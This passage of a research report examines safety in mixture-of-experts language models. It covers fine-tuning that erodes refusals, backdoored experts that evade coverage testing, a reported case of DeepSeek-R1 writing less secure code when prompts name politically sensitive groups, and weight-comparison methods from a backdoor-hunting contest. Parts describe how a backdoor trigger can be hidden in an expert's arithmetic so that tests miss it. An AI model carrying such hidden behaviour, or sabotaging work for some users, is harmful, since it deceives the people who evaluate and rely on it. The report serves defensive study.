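The drift is zero if nothing has changed. If a layer had only two experts and their weights went from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6, the drift would be about 0.18.

Researchers fine-tuned OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on data that contained some harmful examples and, separately, on ordinary instructions alone. Drift and the share of unsafe answers rose in both cases, but much more with the harmful examples. The two were strongly correlated across training runs. A buyer who fine-tunes a sparse model on harmless data may therefore weaken its refusals, as can also happen with a dense model.

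The correlation doesn't establish that drift causes the unsafe answers, because fine-tuning also changes much else. Kim and colleagues went further by adding a penalty on drift to the training, a method they call SafeMoE. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered unsafely after training on 5,000 dialogue summaries and 500 harmful examples.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With the drift penalty |
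|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0% | 62% | 5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3% | 49% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0% | 70% | 1% |

The penalty barely affected the quality of the summaries. It also worked in newer models. In gpt-oss-20b, for instance, training on harmful examples alone raised the share of unsafe answers from 2% to 84%, and the penalty kept it to 7%.

This makes it more likely that drift contributes to the harm, but the penalty may affect more than the router. The router takes the model's internal vectors as input, so a model that must keep routing harmful requests the same way may also have to keep representing them the same way, and that could be what preserves the refusals.

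Stable routing is also not enough to make a model safe, because the experts themselves can be altered. In *RASET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) altered a few experts in three models so that the models would answer harmful requests. The altered models gave usable harmful answers to 61% of the requests on average, and to 46% when SafeMoE's penalty was applied. The router still sent harmful requests to their usual experts.

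### Does routing follow safety or topic?

The researchers who proposed these repairs assume that harmful requests go to particular experts. Kim and colleagues describe a router that sends such requests to "safety-critical" experts, which help the model refuse. Liang and colleagues give the term almost the opposite meaning, using it for the experts that successful jailbreaks activate unusually often. Zhang and colleagues doubt that routing separates safe from harmful requests. They argue that the router mainly chooses experts by topic, and that the decision to refuse happens inside those experts.

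In their cleanest test, they gave three models a harmful request followed by a ready-made refusal, and then the same request followed by a ready-made answer that complied. For each layer, they compared the eight experts with the highest routing weights in the two cases. As a control, they made the same comparison between refusals of two different harmful requests.

| Model | Same request, refusal and compliance | Different requests, both refused |
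|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.92 of 8 shared | 5.34 of 8 shared |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 5.79 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 | 6.71 |

The models used nearly the same experts whether they refused or complied, while a different request brought in more new experts. For Qwen3, the gap is small when measured by which experts were used, but much larger when measured by the full set of routing weights.

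In a second test, Zhang and colleagues added an instruction that made the model refuse harmless tasks. Of the top eight experts, 7.04 stayed the same for a coding task and 7.68 for a translation task. The refused coding and translation tasks shared only 2.93 of their top eight experts. *RARE* (2026) describes similar tests with the same outcome, in which translation, coding and harmful requests formed separate groups whether or not the model refused.

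The evidence about harmful intent is less clear. Zhang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with a similar topic and structure. The routing difference within these pairs was a little over 40% of the difference between random requests, which is not negligible. But the paper lists only seven pairs, and some of them change the topic as well as the intent. For example, a request about breaking up a marriage became one about courting someone. Part of the routing difference may therefore come from the topic.

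Other measurements also show that harmful and harmless prompts mostly use the same experts. Siddiky and colleagues compared 500 prompts of each kind in five models and found that four to seven of the ten busiest experts were the same for both kinds. On a scale from 0 (identical routing) to 1 (no overlap), the two kinds differed by 0.04 or less in every model. Siddiky had also classed most experts as shared in an earlier 20-prompt study of Mixtral.

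Routing could still affect refusals through a handful of experts, even if it follows the topic almost everywhere else. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 MoE layers, so if refusing and complying share on average 7.18 of the top eight experts in each layer, they still differ in about 39 experts across the model. An average over the whole model can't show whether some of those 39 matter a great deal.

Much of the decision to refuse may happen outside the experts. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) separated the refusal signal that passes through the experts from the signal that bypasses them. When the model had safety instructions, more of the control over refusals seemed to lie outside the experts. The study also compared two places to influence refusals: "safety experts" chosen by their routing statistics, and randomly chosen experts. The safety experts were significantly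 better in only one of the models, gpt-oss.

Defenses differ in how they address this uncertainty. *MESA* spreads responsibility for safety across more experts, while *SEAL* (2026) strengthens safety in the shared experts so that it doesn't depend on routing.

### Usage and influence

Siddiky and colleagues found that how often experts run on harmful prompts is a poor guide to which ones are behind a model's refusals. They ranked the experts in each of five models by how much more often they ran on malicious prompts than on benign ones. They also ranked them by estimated influence, based on how much small changes in each expert's routing affect the model's error in predicting the prompt's text. They then disabled the top experts on each list and counted refusals on 100 new malicious prompts.

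Removing the experts with the highest estimated influence reduced refusals more than removing those on the comparison list in 24 of 25 comparisons, and always more than removing randomly chosen experts did on average. The result was the same when the lists were matched by the amount of routing their experts handled instead of by the number of experts. When the lists took the same number of experts from every layer, removing the high-influence experts reduced refusals more in 23 comparisons and equally in two. The 25 comparisons are not independent, because they use five list sizes in each of five models and the longer lists contain the shorter ones.

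| Model | Refusals before | Fewest refusals after removing influential experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 58 of 100 | 49 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 94 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 82 | 59 |
| OLMoE | 34 | 9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 94 | 74 |

Removing the experts with the highest usage scores made OLMoE refuse more often. Removing influential experts had by far the largest effect in OLMoE, but this model refused only a third of the malicious prompts to begin with. The other four models kept more than 70% of their refusals after influential experts were removed. A few experts clearly affect refusals but don't control them in most of these models.

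Low usage is no better a sign of influence, because the experts that mattered most to refusals in this study were used more than average on malicious prompts. The 21 influential experts in OLMoE are about 2% of its routed experts but handled roughly 5% of the routing on those prompts. The 57 in Qwen3-30B-A3B are 0.9% of the total and also handled roughly 5%, so they ran more than five times as often as an average expert. A safety test made up of malicious prompts would have activated these influential experts many times.

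### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

The best-known report of a possible hidden condition in a released MoE model is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the American security company CrowdStrike. It found that DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned topics that are politically sensitive in China.

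The researchers ran the open-weight model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's own app or online service could not affect the results. They wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the model's instructions. Some versions added details that had no bearing on the task, such as that the code was for a financial institution or for an organization based in Taiwan. They ran every combination five times, which gave 30,250 answers per model, and another language model graded the security of each answer. In a sample of 85, the grader agreed with a human 91% of the time on whether the code was vulnerable.

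DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 27.2% of its answers when the instructions said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, compared with 19% when they included no such detail. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the requests on behalf of Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full solution in its written reasoning.

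The size of the effect is uncertain. Each version of the instructions produced only 250 answers. If the figures of 19% and 27.2% are each based on 250 answers, they differ by about 2.2 standard errors, and a few differences this large would arise by chance among 121 versions. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because the topics with worse results had something obvious in common. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, which covered an earlier release of the results, gives a baseline of about 23% rather than 19%.

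*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, describes four failed approaches to reproducing the finding, including a smaller version of the original design and a set of 282 security tests graded without a language model. None showed a noticeable difference between two of the political triggers and a control. But the smaller version had only 100 answers per condition, so an increase from 19% to 27.2% would be only 1.4 standard errors. In one of the tests, the model wrote vulnerable code 85% of the time without any trigger, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. gersonkroiz also points out that the original report omits many details of the design. The failure is a reason to doubt the size of the effect, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

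If the effect is real, it has several possible explanations. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* reports that CrowdStrike at first considered both deliberate sabotage of disfavored groups and a more innocent explanation, that the training data contained worse code from some regions. By November, CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested instead that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line had given the model negative associations with certain names, which affected its unrelated work.

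This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in other areas. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment in several models, but *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it much more brittle than earlier work implied and very sensitive to minor properties of the training data, such as answer length. CrowdStrike's explanation is plausible but untested, because CrowdStrike had no access to DeepSeek's training data and didn't compare versions of the model from before and after political training.

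The study doesn't connect the insecure code to particular experts, because CrowdStrike examined answers and written reasoning but did not record which experts ran. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, a dense 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. That model has no experts, but it showed the same bias, often more strongly. DeepSeek-R1 could still store the association in a few experts, but the behavior can evidently occur without them.

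Mentioning Tibet changes the topic of the prompt, so it would probably change the routing whether or not the newly selected experts affected security. Recording which experts the model used would therefore not show that they caused the less secure code. To show that they did, an experimenter would have to keep the mention of Tibet, force the model to use the routing from the neutral prompt, and see whether the code became more secure.

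## Testing by coverage

The third premise is that evaluation misses harmful behavior because the component responsible for it seldom runs. If so, testers should be able to find the behavior by making every component run. Programmers have long tested software this way, and researchers have applied the same principle to neural networks since 2017.

### From lines of code to neurons

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines that at least one test executes. Low coverage is clearly bad, but a program with high coverage can still have bugs. Suppose a line divides 100 by $x - 7$. A test with $x = 10$ executes the line and passes, so the line counts as covered, but the program still crashes when $x$ is 7.

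Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, adapted the idea to neural networks. Code coverage is of little use there, because nearly the same lines of code process every input. In most of the systems they tested, a single random input executed 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons. They therefore counted neurons instead. If $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ the set of test inputs and $\text{out}(n, x)$ the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$, neuron coverage is

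$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|},$$

where $t$ is a threshold such as zero. In their example, a picture of a red car activates five of the eight neurons in a small network, which gives a coverage of 62.5%.

To explain why coverage matters, they describe a program that misbehaves only when its input is one particular number. Random tests will almost never include that number, but a coverage report would show that the faulty line had not run. Their neural network example is an image classifier that mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. Neuron coverage helps less here. If one neuron responds to red and another to noses, a red car and an ordinary face will activate both. Neuron coverage then counts both neurons as tested, although no test contained a red nose.

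Testers also can't tell from coverage which answers are wrong. Pei and colleagues addressed this by searching for inputs on which several networks trained for the same task gave different answers, while also trying to activate neurons that earlier inputs hadn't activated. They found thousands of errors in 15 networks, including one in which a driving system turned the wrong way when a picture was slightly darker. Because the search combined both goals, the results don't show how much coverage contributed. Pei and colleagues also warn that high coverage alone may not expose many errors.

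### Does neuron coverage track faults?

Later researchers tested the link between coverage and errors more directly and found little support for it. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated 2,095 test suites for eight image models and checked whether suites with higher coverage exposed more errors. The correlation was strong and positive in only 2 of 64 results and negative in 33. Suites with higher coverage also tended to contain less natural images. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared coverage with measures of how well a network withstands small changes to its input. One of these measures had a weak negative correlation with neuron coverage, between −0.16 and −0.29.

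Code coverage raises similar doubts in ordinary software. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that it may not correlate with the number of faults that tests find.

Most of this work used image models. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage criteria on transformer language models, all dense, with 12 million to 7 billion parameters. The criteria included plain neuron coverage, two that count neurons whose output goes outside the range seen in training, and more complicated ones based on how neurons vary together.

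For their main experiment, they took 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each. They changed characters or words in both, keeping the model's answer the same in the noisy version and making it wrong in the error-revealing version. They then added one set or the other to the original inputs and measured how much coverage rose. If coverage tracks faults, the error-revealing inputs should raise it much more than the noisy ones.

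Error-revealing inputs raised coverage only slightly more than noisy inputs did. The difference is given as 0.32 percentage points in the paper's abstract and 0.28 in another passage, while averaging the 33 results in its table gives about 0.23, with a rise of 4.6 points for noisy inputs and 4.8 for error-revealing ones. The difference was statistically significant for several criteria, so it is probably real, but it is too small to help a tester. Nearly all the new coverage came from adding new inputs, whether or not the model got them wrong.

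BERT, one of the models, already had 100% neuron coverage at the lowest threshold on the original inputs, all of which it classified correctly. Changing a few characters could still make it fail, but no failure could raise its coverage further.

They also tested whether coverage can guide the search for errors. They made random changes to 1,000 starting inputs, kept the altered inputs that raised coverage, and changed those further. The table shows how many of 10,000 new inputs revealed errors.

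| Guidance | Error-revealing inputs | Gain over random changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 0.15 points |
| Outputs above or below the training range | 1,815 | 2.26 points |
| Outputs above the training range | 1,801 | 2.12 points |
| All three criteria | 2,045 | 4.56 points |

The abstract's figure of 4.56% is therefore the gain from combining all three criteria. The introduction gives 3.35%, which matches none of these results. Testing with the combined criteria found 29% more errors than random changes did, which is useful, but plain neuron coverage contributed almost nothing on its own. The better criteria measure whether activity is unusually strong or weak, rather than only whether a neuron is active.

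These errors are ordinary mistakes that small changes to a text can cause, so the study doesn't directly measure how well coverage finds backdoors. Its method would probably do worse on a backdoor with a short trigger. Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in an input, so a neuron that outputs 10 on two trigger tokens and zero on the other 198 would average 0.1, below every threshold they used.

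### Coverage of experts and pairs of experts

In an MoE model, testers can count experts instead of neurons. Let $c_i(D)$ be the number of tokens in a test set $D$ for which the router selects expert $i$, and let $M$ be the number of routed experts. Expert coverage at a minimum count of $m$ is

$$C_m(D) = \frac{|\{i : c_i(D) \ge m\}|}{M}.$$

Pair coverage is the share of expert pairs in a layer that the router has selected together for at least one token. Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two per token, and a test set contains four tokens.

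| Token | Experts selected |
|---|---|
| First | 1 and 2 |
| Second | 1 and 3 |
| Third | 1 and 2 |
| Fourth | 2 and 4 |

Every expert has run at least once, so $C_1$ is 100%. Experts 3 and 4 have each run only once, so $C_2$ is 50%. Pair coverage is also 50%, because the test has used three of the six possible pairs. Like the neurons for red and for noses, experts 3 and 4 have each run, but never together.

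Expert coverage has some advantages over the more elaborate criteria for neurons. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that a coverage measure should never fall when testers add tests, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum. They say that a leading criterion, based on how widely neuron outputs vary, fails all three requirements. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Expert coverage never falls as tests are added, is the same in any order, and has a maximum of 100%.

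Coverage of single experts is also easy to raise. A layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 routed experts and runs six per token, so 64 tokens could in principle cover them all. Real routing is less even, but no layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had more than one unused expert on the half-million-token samples described earlier. Covering pairs is harder. The DeepSeek layer has 73,536 possible pairs and each token covers 15, so a test needs at least 4,903 tokens, and in practice far more because the router keeps choosing the same common pairs. It may never choose some pairs, whatever the text, so full pair coverage may be impossible. There are far too many possible sets of six experts to cover them all.

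An expert is also a coarse unit for measuring coverage. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) identified the neurons that matter most for particular subjects, such as code, and found them spread over several experts but concentrated in a minority of them. A test can therefore activate an expert without activating the neurons inside it that matter for another subject. Testers could count neurons within experts instead, but they would then face the problems that Ren and colleagues found in dense models.

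### Forcing the altered experts to run

Testing the third premise requires holding the trigger fixed and varying whether the expert runs. Wang and colleagues did this with their BadMoE backdoors in Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE. They took 200 inputs without the trigger and forced the router to select the altered experts at positions matching the trigger's. They kept the number of selected experts and their total weight the same, so the layer otherwise worked normally.

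The planted response, an insult at the start of the answer, appeared in 0 of 200 cases in each model. With the trigger present and the router working normally, it had appeared in at least 98% of cases. An evaluator who had identified the altered experts and made them run would still have seen nothing wrong.

The override affected only a few positions in one layer, but running the altered experts more often did not expose the backdoor in Mixtral either. The router already chose each of them for about a fifth of the tokens in ordinary text. This result does not extend to every attack. For example, the poisoned math expert in MOEVIL had no secret trigger, and the problem there was how much weight the router gave it.

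The BadMoE result makes sense because an expert's output depends on the vector it receives. By the time a token reaches the altered layer, attention has mixed information from earlier tokens into its vector $x$, including whether a trigger appeared. An attacker could, for instance, train an expert to compute

$$E'(x) = E(x) + v \cdot \max(0,\; d \cdot x - b),$$

where $E$ is the original expert, $v$ is a vector that pushes the model toward the planted answer, $d$ is a direction that the trigger produces in $x$, and $b$ is a threshold. Suppose $b = 3$ and $d \cdot x$ stays between −1 and 1 on ordinary text. The added term is then exactly zero, and the altered expert gives the same output as the original on a million ordinary tokens. If the trigger raises $d \cdot x$ to 5, the expert adds $2v$.

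Real backdoors are less clear-cut, but the altered experts do behave differently when the trigger is present. Wang and colleagues measured the typical size of each expert's output on 500 prompts with and without the trigger, counting only the tokens that the expert processed. In DeepSeek-MoE, one altered expert's typical output size rose from 0.30 to 4.57 with the trigger, a factor of about 15, while the other's rose by only about a tenth.

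In ordinary software, a condition like this often has its own line of code, and a coverage report shows that the line never ran. In the altered expert, the condition is part of the arithmetic that runs on every token. Tracking which neurons inside the expert become active might reveal one that never does, as in the simplified formula. But many harmless neurons are also inactive on any given test, and an attacker can spread the condition over neurons that are active on ordinary text, as Liu and colleagues did in their attack on dense networks.

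### Trying many kinds of input

Testing a wide range of inputs may not expose a backdoor if the evaluator can't guess its trigger. In the test by Wang and colleagues mentioned earlier, 2,464 varied inputs without a trigger set off the backdoor only once, when DeepSeek-MoE answered a news item with the planted insult.

The researchers didn't report expert coverage for these inputs, but the altered experts almost certainly ran many times, since even the least used one had run on 0.30% of tokens in ordinary prompts. An attentive evaluator might have investigated the one accidental insult, but a single strange answer among thousands is easy to dismiss as an error. Wang and colleagues caution that text from other domains might trigger the backdoors more often.

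### How much a clean test proves

A test with no failures still limits how common a failure can be. If a failure occurs on a fraction $p$ of prompts, the chance of seeing none in $N$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^N$. The largest $p$ that would still produce a clean test at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound. Setting the chance equal to 0.05 gives

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

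For 200 prompts without a failure, the bound is 1.5%. Wang and colleagues give 1.9% because they use a slightly more conservative, two-sided method. For the 2,464 inputs with no insult, the two methods give 0.12% and 0.16%.

Suppose that one in every ten million prompts from ordinary users meets a harmful condition. The table compares the bound with the chance that a random test of the same size contains no such prompt.

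| Prompts tested, no failures | Upper bound on failure rate | Chance of missing the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 99.998% |
| 2,464 | 0.12% | 99.98% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 99.0% |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 36.8% |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 5.0% |

A developer who tests 100,000 prompts therefore has a 99% chance of missing the condition, even if every expert runs thousands of times. A service that handles a billion prompts a day would encounter it about 100 times daily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that events developers never observed are likely to become prominent after release because of the scale of use.

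The bound depends on two assumptions that a backdoor can easily violate. The first is that the test prompts are independent. A date trigger violates this assumption because all the prompts share the date of the test, so thirty million prompts are no better than one for detecting the trigger.

The other assumption is that test prompts resemble the prompts the model will receive in use. An attacker who knows the trigger can include it in every prompt, so for that attacker the failure rate may be close to 100% even if ordinary users would never enter the trigger. The bound therefore limits accidental harm but gives almost no assurance against deliberate use of a backdoor. Testers also can't easily try every trigger. A million tokens of text contain about a million adjacent pairs, which is at most 0.04% of the 2.5 billion possible two-token triggers. A defender with access to the model can instead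 try to reconstruct the trigger by inspecting the model's internal computation, but this is not coverage testing.

### Where coverage helps

Coverage is more useful against faults that appear whenever an expert runs. For example, an error in copying a model's files could damage one expert so that it produces only nonsense. The expert imagined at the start, which always causes harm but runs only on an obscure programming language, is a similar case. A coverage report would show that such an expert hadn't run, and a few prompts that make it run would expose the problem. The third premise is correct for faults like these.

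The same statistics suggest how often each expert should run during testing. Under the exact version of the bound, an expert that has run in only one prompt, without harm, could still cause harm in up to 95% of the prompts that use it, so counting experts that have run "at least once" is a very weak standard. If an expert has run in 300 varied prompts without harm, the bound falls to about 1%. Testers should count prompts instead of tokens, because tokens in the same prompt are far from independent.

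Coverage can also reduce the number of prompts such testing needs. If the router uses an expert for one prompt in a hundred, testers would need about 30,000 random prompts to see it run in 300. If they record which prompts use the expert and write similar ones, a few hundred may be enough. The bound then applies only to prompts like those, and the expert could still behave differently on a subject the testers left out.

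Coverage is also useful for checking the test set itself. Ren and colleagues built sets of inputs whose variety they knew in advance and tested whether coverage ranked them correctly. On classification tasks, it did so in 26 of 33 cases when the sets differed in how widely their inputs were spread, and in 30 of 33 when they differed in how many categories they included. A safety test that leaves a model's image experts or its experts for another language idle is probably too narrow, even if nothing is wrong with those experts. The coverage report gives the evaluator a list of what to add.

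Tests that aim for coverage may also find different faults than other methods do. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication study, confirmed that coverage-driven searches are less effective than searches that use the model's gradients, which show how to change an input to make an error more likely. However, retraining the model on errors from the gradient search did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven search had found. This is a reason to use coverage alongside stronger methods.

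### Forecasting rare behavior from smaller tests

For some rare behaviors, testers can learn more from a small test than the $3/N$ bound implies, because a prompt that produced a safe answer may still have had a small probability of producing a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses these probabilities, called elicitation probabilities, to predict how risk grows as a model receives more prompts. The method fits an extreme-value distribution, which describes the largest values in a sample, to the highest probabilities in a test set.

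Suppose that the highest probability of a harmful answer is $10^{-16}$ among 100 prompts, $10^{-8}$ among 1,000 and $10^{-4}$ among 10,000. The exponent halves each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the trend continues, the worst of 100,000 prompts will produce a harmful answer with a probability of about $10^{-2}$, so repeating that prompt a few hundred times would probably produce one. A tester could predict this without having observed any harmful answers.

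Other methods also try to replace brute-force sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers outputs with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, for which simple sampling takes too much computation. Its method splits a rare event into less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, if an event requires six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the previous ones, its probability is one in a million, but a tester can estimate the probability of each step from a modest sample. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes another way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs, to help developers decide whether to release a model.

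Both the extrapolation and the step-by-step method need the harmful behavior to emerge gradually, which may not happen with a well-made backdoor. In BadMoE, the planted insult almost never appeared without the trigger and almost always appeared with it, so a trend among ordinary prompts could continue smoothly with no sign of the jump. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* also assumes that past prompts are representative of future ones, and an attacker can break that assumption by typing the trigger.

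Less precise backdoors may be easier to detect. The poisoned models in *SilentCall* and the sleeper agents both sometimes misbehaved without the exact trigger. In such cases, the probability of the harmful answer may rise well before a tester finds the trigger. But the tester has to know which answer to measure, as with the randomness test in *SilentCall*.

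## Comparing weights with a trusted copy

A defender who has a clean version of a suspect model can subtract one set of parameters from the other to find exactly where the two differ, without guessing which inputs to try. This works even for experts that no test has run. If the fourth premise is correct and weight-level inspection can find what testing misses, it should do so when a clean version is available.

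The simplest case is a redistributor who claims to offer an unmodified copy. The defender can compute a checksum, a short number derived from a file's contents, for both versions. If the checksums differ and a change of file format doesn't explain it, the claim is false. But most people who redistribute a model say they have fine-tuned it, so the defender expects a difference and has to work out what the changes do.

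### Decomposing the difference

Most of a language model's parameters are in matrices, tables of numbers that turn one vector into another. For each matrix, the defender computes

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{trusted}}.$$

The result may have millions of entries, which mean little one by one. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites it as a sum of simpler parts:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta W x = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\,u_i.$$

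Each part has an input direction $v_i$, an output direction $u_i$ and a strength $\sigma_i$. It adds $u_i$ to the output in proportion to $\sigma_i$ and to how far the input $x$ points along $v_i$. If a few parts are much stronger than the rest, the defender can concentrate on those.

Suppose that

$$W_{\text{trusted}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{\text{suspect}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.24 & 1.32 \\ 0.18 & 3.24 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.24 & 0.32 \\ 0.18 & 0.24 \end{pmatrix}.$$

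All four entries have changed, but a single part accounts for the whole difference, with $\sigma = 0.5$, $u = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The input (0.6, 0.8) points along $v$, and its output changes by (0.4, 0.3). The input (0.8, −0.6) is at a right angle to $v$, so its output doesn't change.

The defender can then look for tokens that match the input direction $v$. The model has a vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the change responds most to tokens whose vectors point most nearly along $v$. If "pi" has the vector (0.5, 0.9), "tree" has (0.9, −0.5) and "seven" has (−0.2, 0.3), their dot products with $v$ are 1.02, 0.14 and 0.12, so the defender would start by trying prompts about pi. The defender can project output directions onto the vocabulary in the same way to get an idea of what the change might make the model write.

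### Amplifying the difference

The defender can also exaggerate the change and see what the model does:

$$W(\alpha) = W_{\text{trusted}} + \alpha\,\Delta W.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the trusted model and setting it to 1 gives the suspect one. Larger values can make the model produce the planted output without the trigger. In the example, a trigger that points along $v$ moves the suspect model's output by 0.5. An ordinary input with $v \cdot x = 0.1$ moves it by only 0.05, too little to notice. At $\alpha = 10$, the ordinary input moves the output by 0.5, as much as the trigger does in the suspect model.

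Amplification also magnifies every harmless change that the fine-tuning made, and at high values it breaks the model. It also fails if ordinary inputs don't evoke the planted response at all. The hypothetical altered expert in the discussion of coverage added exactly zero until the trigger pushed its input past a threshold, so multiplying its contribution by ten would have no effect on ordinary inputs. Subtracting the trusted copy's weights would still show the parameters that the attacker had added.

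### The Jane Street contest

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to test such methods on models with planted backdoors. According to the announcement (reproduced in an entrant's account, *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*), each model had a hidden trigger that "causes dramatically different behavior". Jane Street published the parameters of a small warm-up model and three large ones. The large models take up about 600 gigabytes each, so entrants could also prompt them online and retrieve their internal activations.

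Jane Street did not say which models it had started from. Entrants worked this out from the configuration files and the size of the weight differences. The warm-up was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a dense model, and the others were versions of DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model with 671 billion parameters. Both originals are public, so entrants could use them as trusted copies.

Jane Street announced the winners on May 12. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, reports that about 15 of roughly 100 entrants solved the warm-up, three fully solved model 1, and nobody solved models 2 and 3. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by the entrant tushardahiya, gives the same numbers in its summary of Jane Street's update on the results.

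| Model | Trigger | Planted behavior | Solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | First 15 digits of pi | Recites the golden ratio in English words | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A grid of "O" and "." cells | Works out the next step of the Game of Life | 3 |
| Models 2 and 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |

The Game of Life is a mathematical game played on a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three.

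### How entrants solved the warm-up and model 1

Amplification worked well on the warm-up. In the forum thread *Warmup task*, an entrant describes subtracting the original Qwen model and finding changes in 84 matrices, three in the feed-forward part of each of the 28 layers. The entrant then raised $\alpha$ step by step. At 0 the model said it was Qwen, at about 2 it said it was Claude, made by Anthropic, and at about 5 it mostly repeated the digits of the golden ratio. Had the entrant stopped at 2, they would have reported the wrong behavior.

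Two other accounts report the same digits at similar settings and gibberish at around 10. One of them, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, is by a two-person team that also found the golden ratio without altering the weights. They compared the two models' probabilities for each next token and built up text from the tokens that the backdoored model favored most relative to the original. After about 100 tokens, several of the leading candidate texts contained the golden ratio.

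The golden ratio recitation suggested that another famous constant might be the trigger, and prompts about pi did set it off. The official trigger was harder to confirm. In ricsonc's thread *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, an entrant reported testing six versions of pi's opening digits, of different lengths. The model recited the golden ratio in only 8 of about 1,200 samples, while casual mentions of pi or even pie also worked. Jane Street acknowledged that the trigger was broader than it had intended. A broader trigger helps defenders because it is easier to find, and any version of it is reason enough to reject the model.

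*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* is an entrant's account of uncovering Model 1's backdoor by decomposing the changes to its weights. The entrant had spent roughly a month studying the large models' answers and activations without finding a trigger. On the last day, the entrant compared the main directions of the weight changes across layers. Layers 3, 4 and 5 had similar input directions, and projecting these onto the vocabulary put tokens containing "O" and ".O" near the top. Google's Gemini model, given lists of such tokens and some of the resulting prompts, soon suggested the Game of Life.

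The entrant then tested the idea by giving both models a three-by-three grid with the rows ".O.", "OOO" and "...". Model 1 counted each cell's live neighbors and wrote out the correct next grid, while model 2 described the grid as a diamond-like shape. But model 1 behaved normally when "Solve this:" came before the grid or when the grid used X instead of O, so an evaluator could easily have tried something close to the trigger and missed the hidden behavior.

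Neither method worked in every case. Projection had produced mostly junk on the warm-up, apart from the word "point" in the last few layers, and the same entrant made no progress on models 2 and 3. But weight comparison clearly succeeded on model 1, where it revealed a strange behavior that a month of prompting had not.

### The changes were in attention

Both *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* and *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* report that the three large models differed from DeepSeek-V3 only in three kinds of attention matrix. Two compute the queries, which determine what information attention collects from other tokens, and the third combines the collected information. The experts and routers were unchanged.

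Attention runs on every token, so activating more experts could not have caused another altered component to run. The simple attack tested alongside BadMoE also left every expert unchanged, but the models were much smaller.

The experts may still have helped to produce the behavior, because they process the vectors that the altered attention passes on. The contest organizers chose which parts to train, so we can't infer from the contest where a real attacker would hide a backdoor. A defender should therefore compare the whole model with the trusted copy, which takes little more work than comparing only the experts, because the experts hold most of the parameters.

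### Confident answers that were wrong

In a March post, Kruger announced triggers for all three large models, but all three were wrong. Kruger's later account of the results corrects that post.

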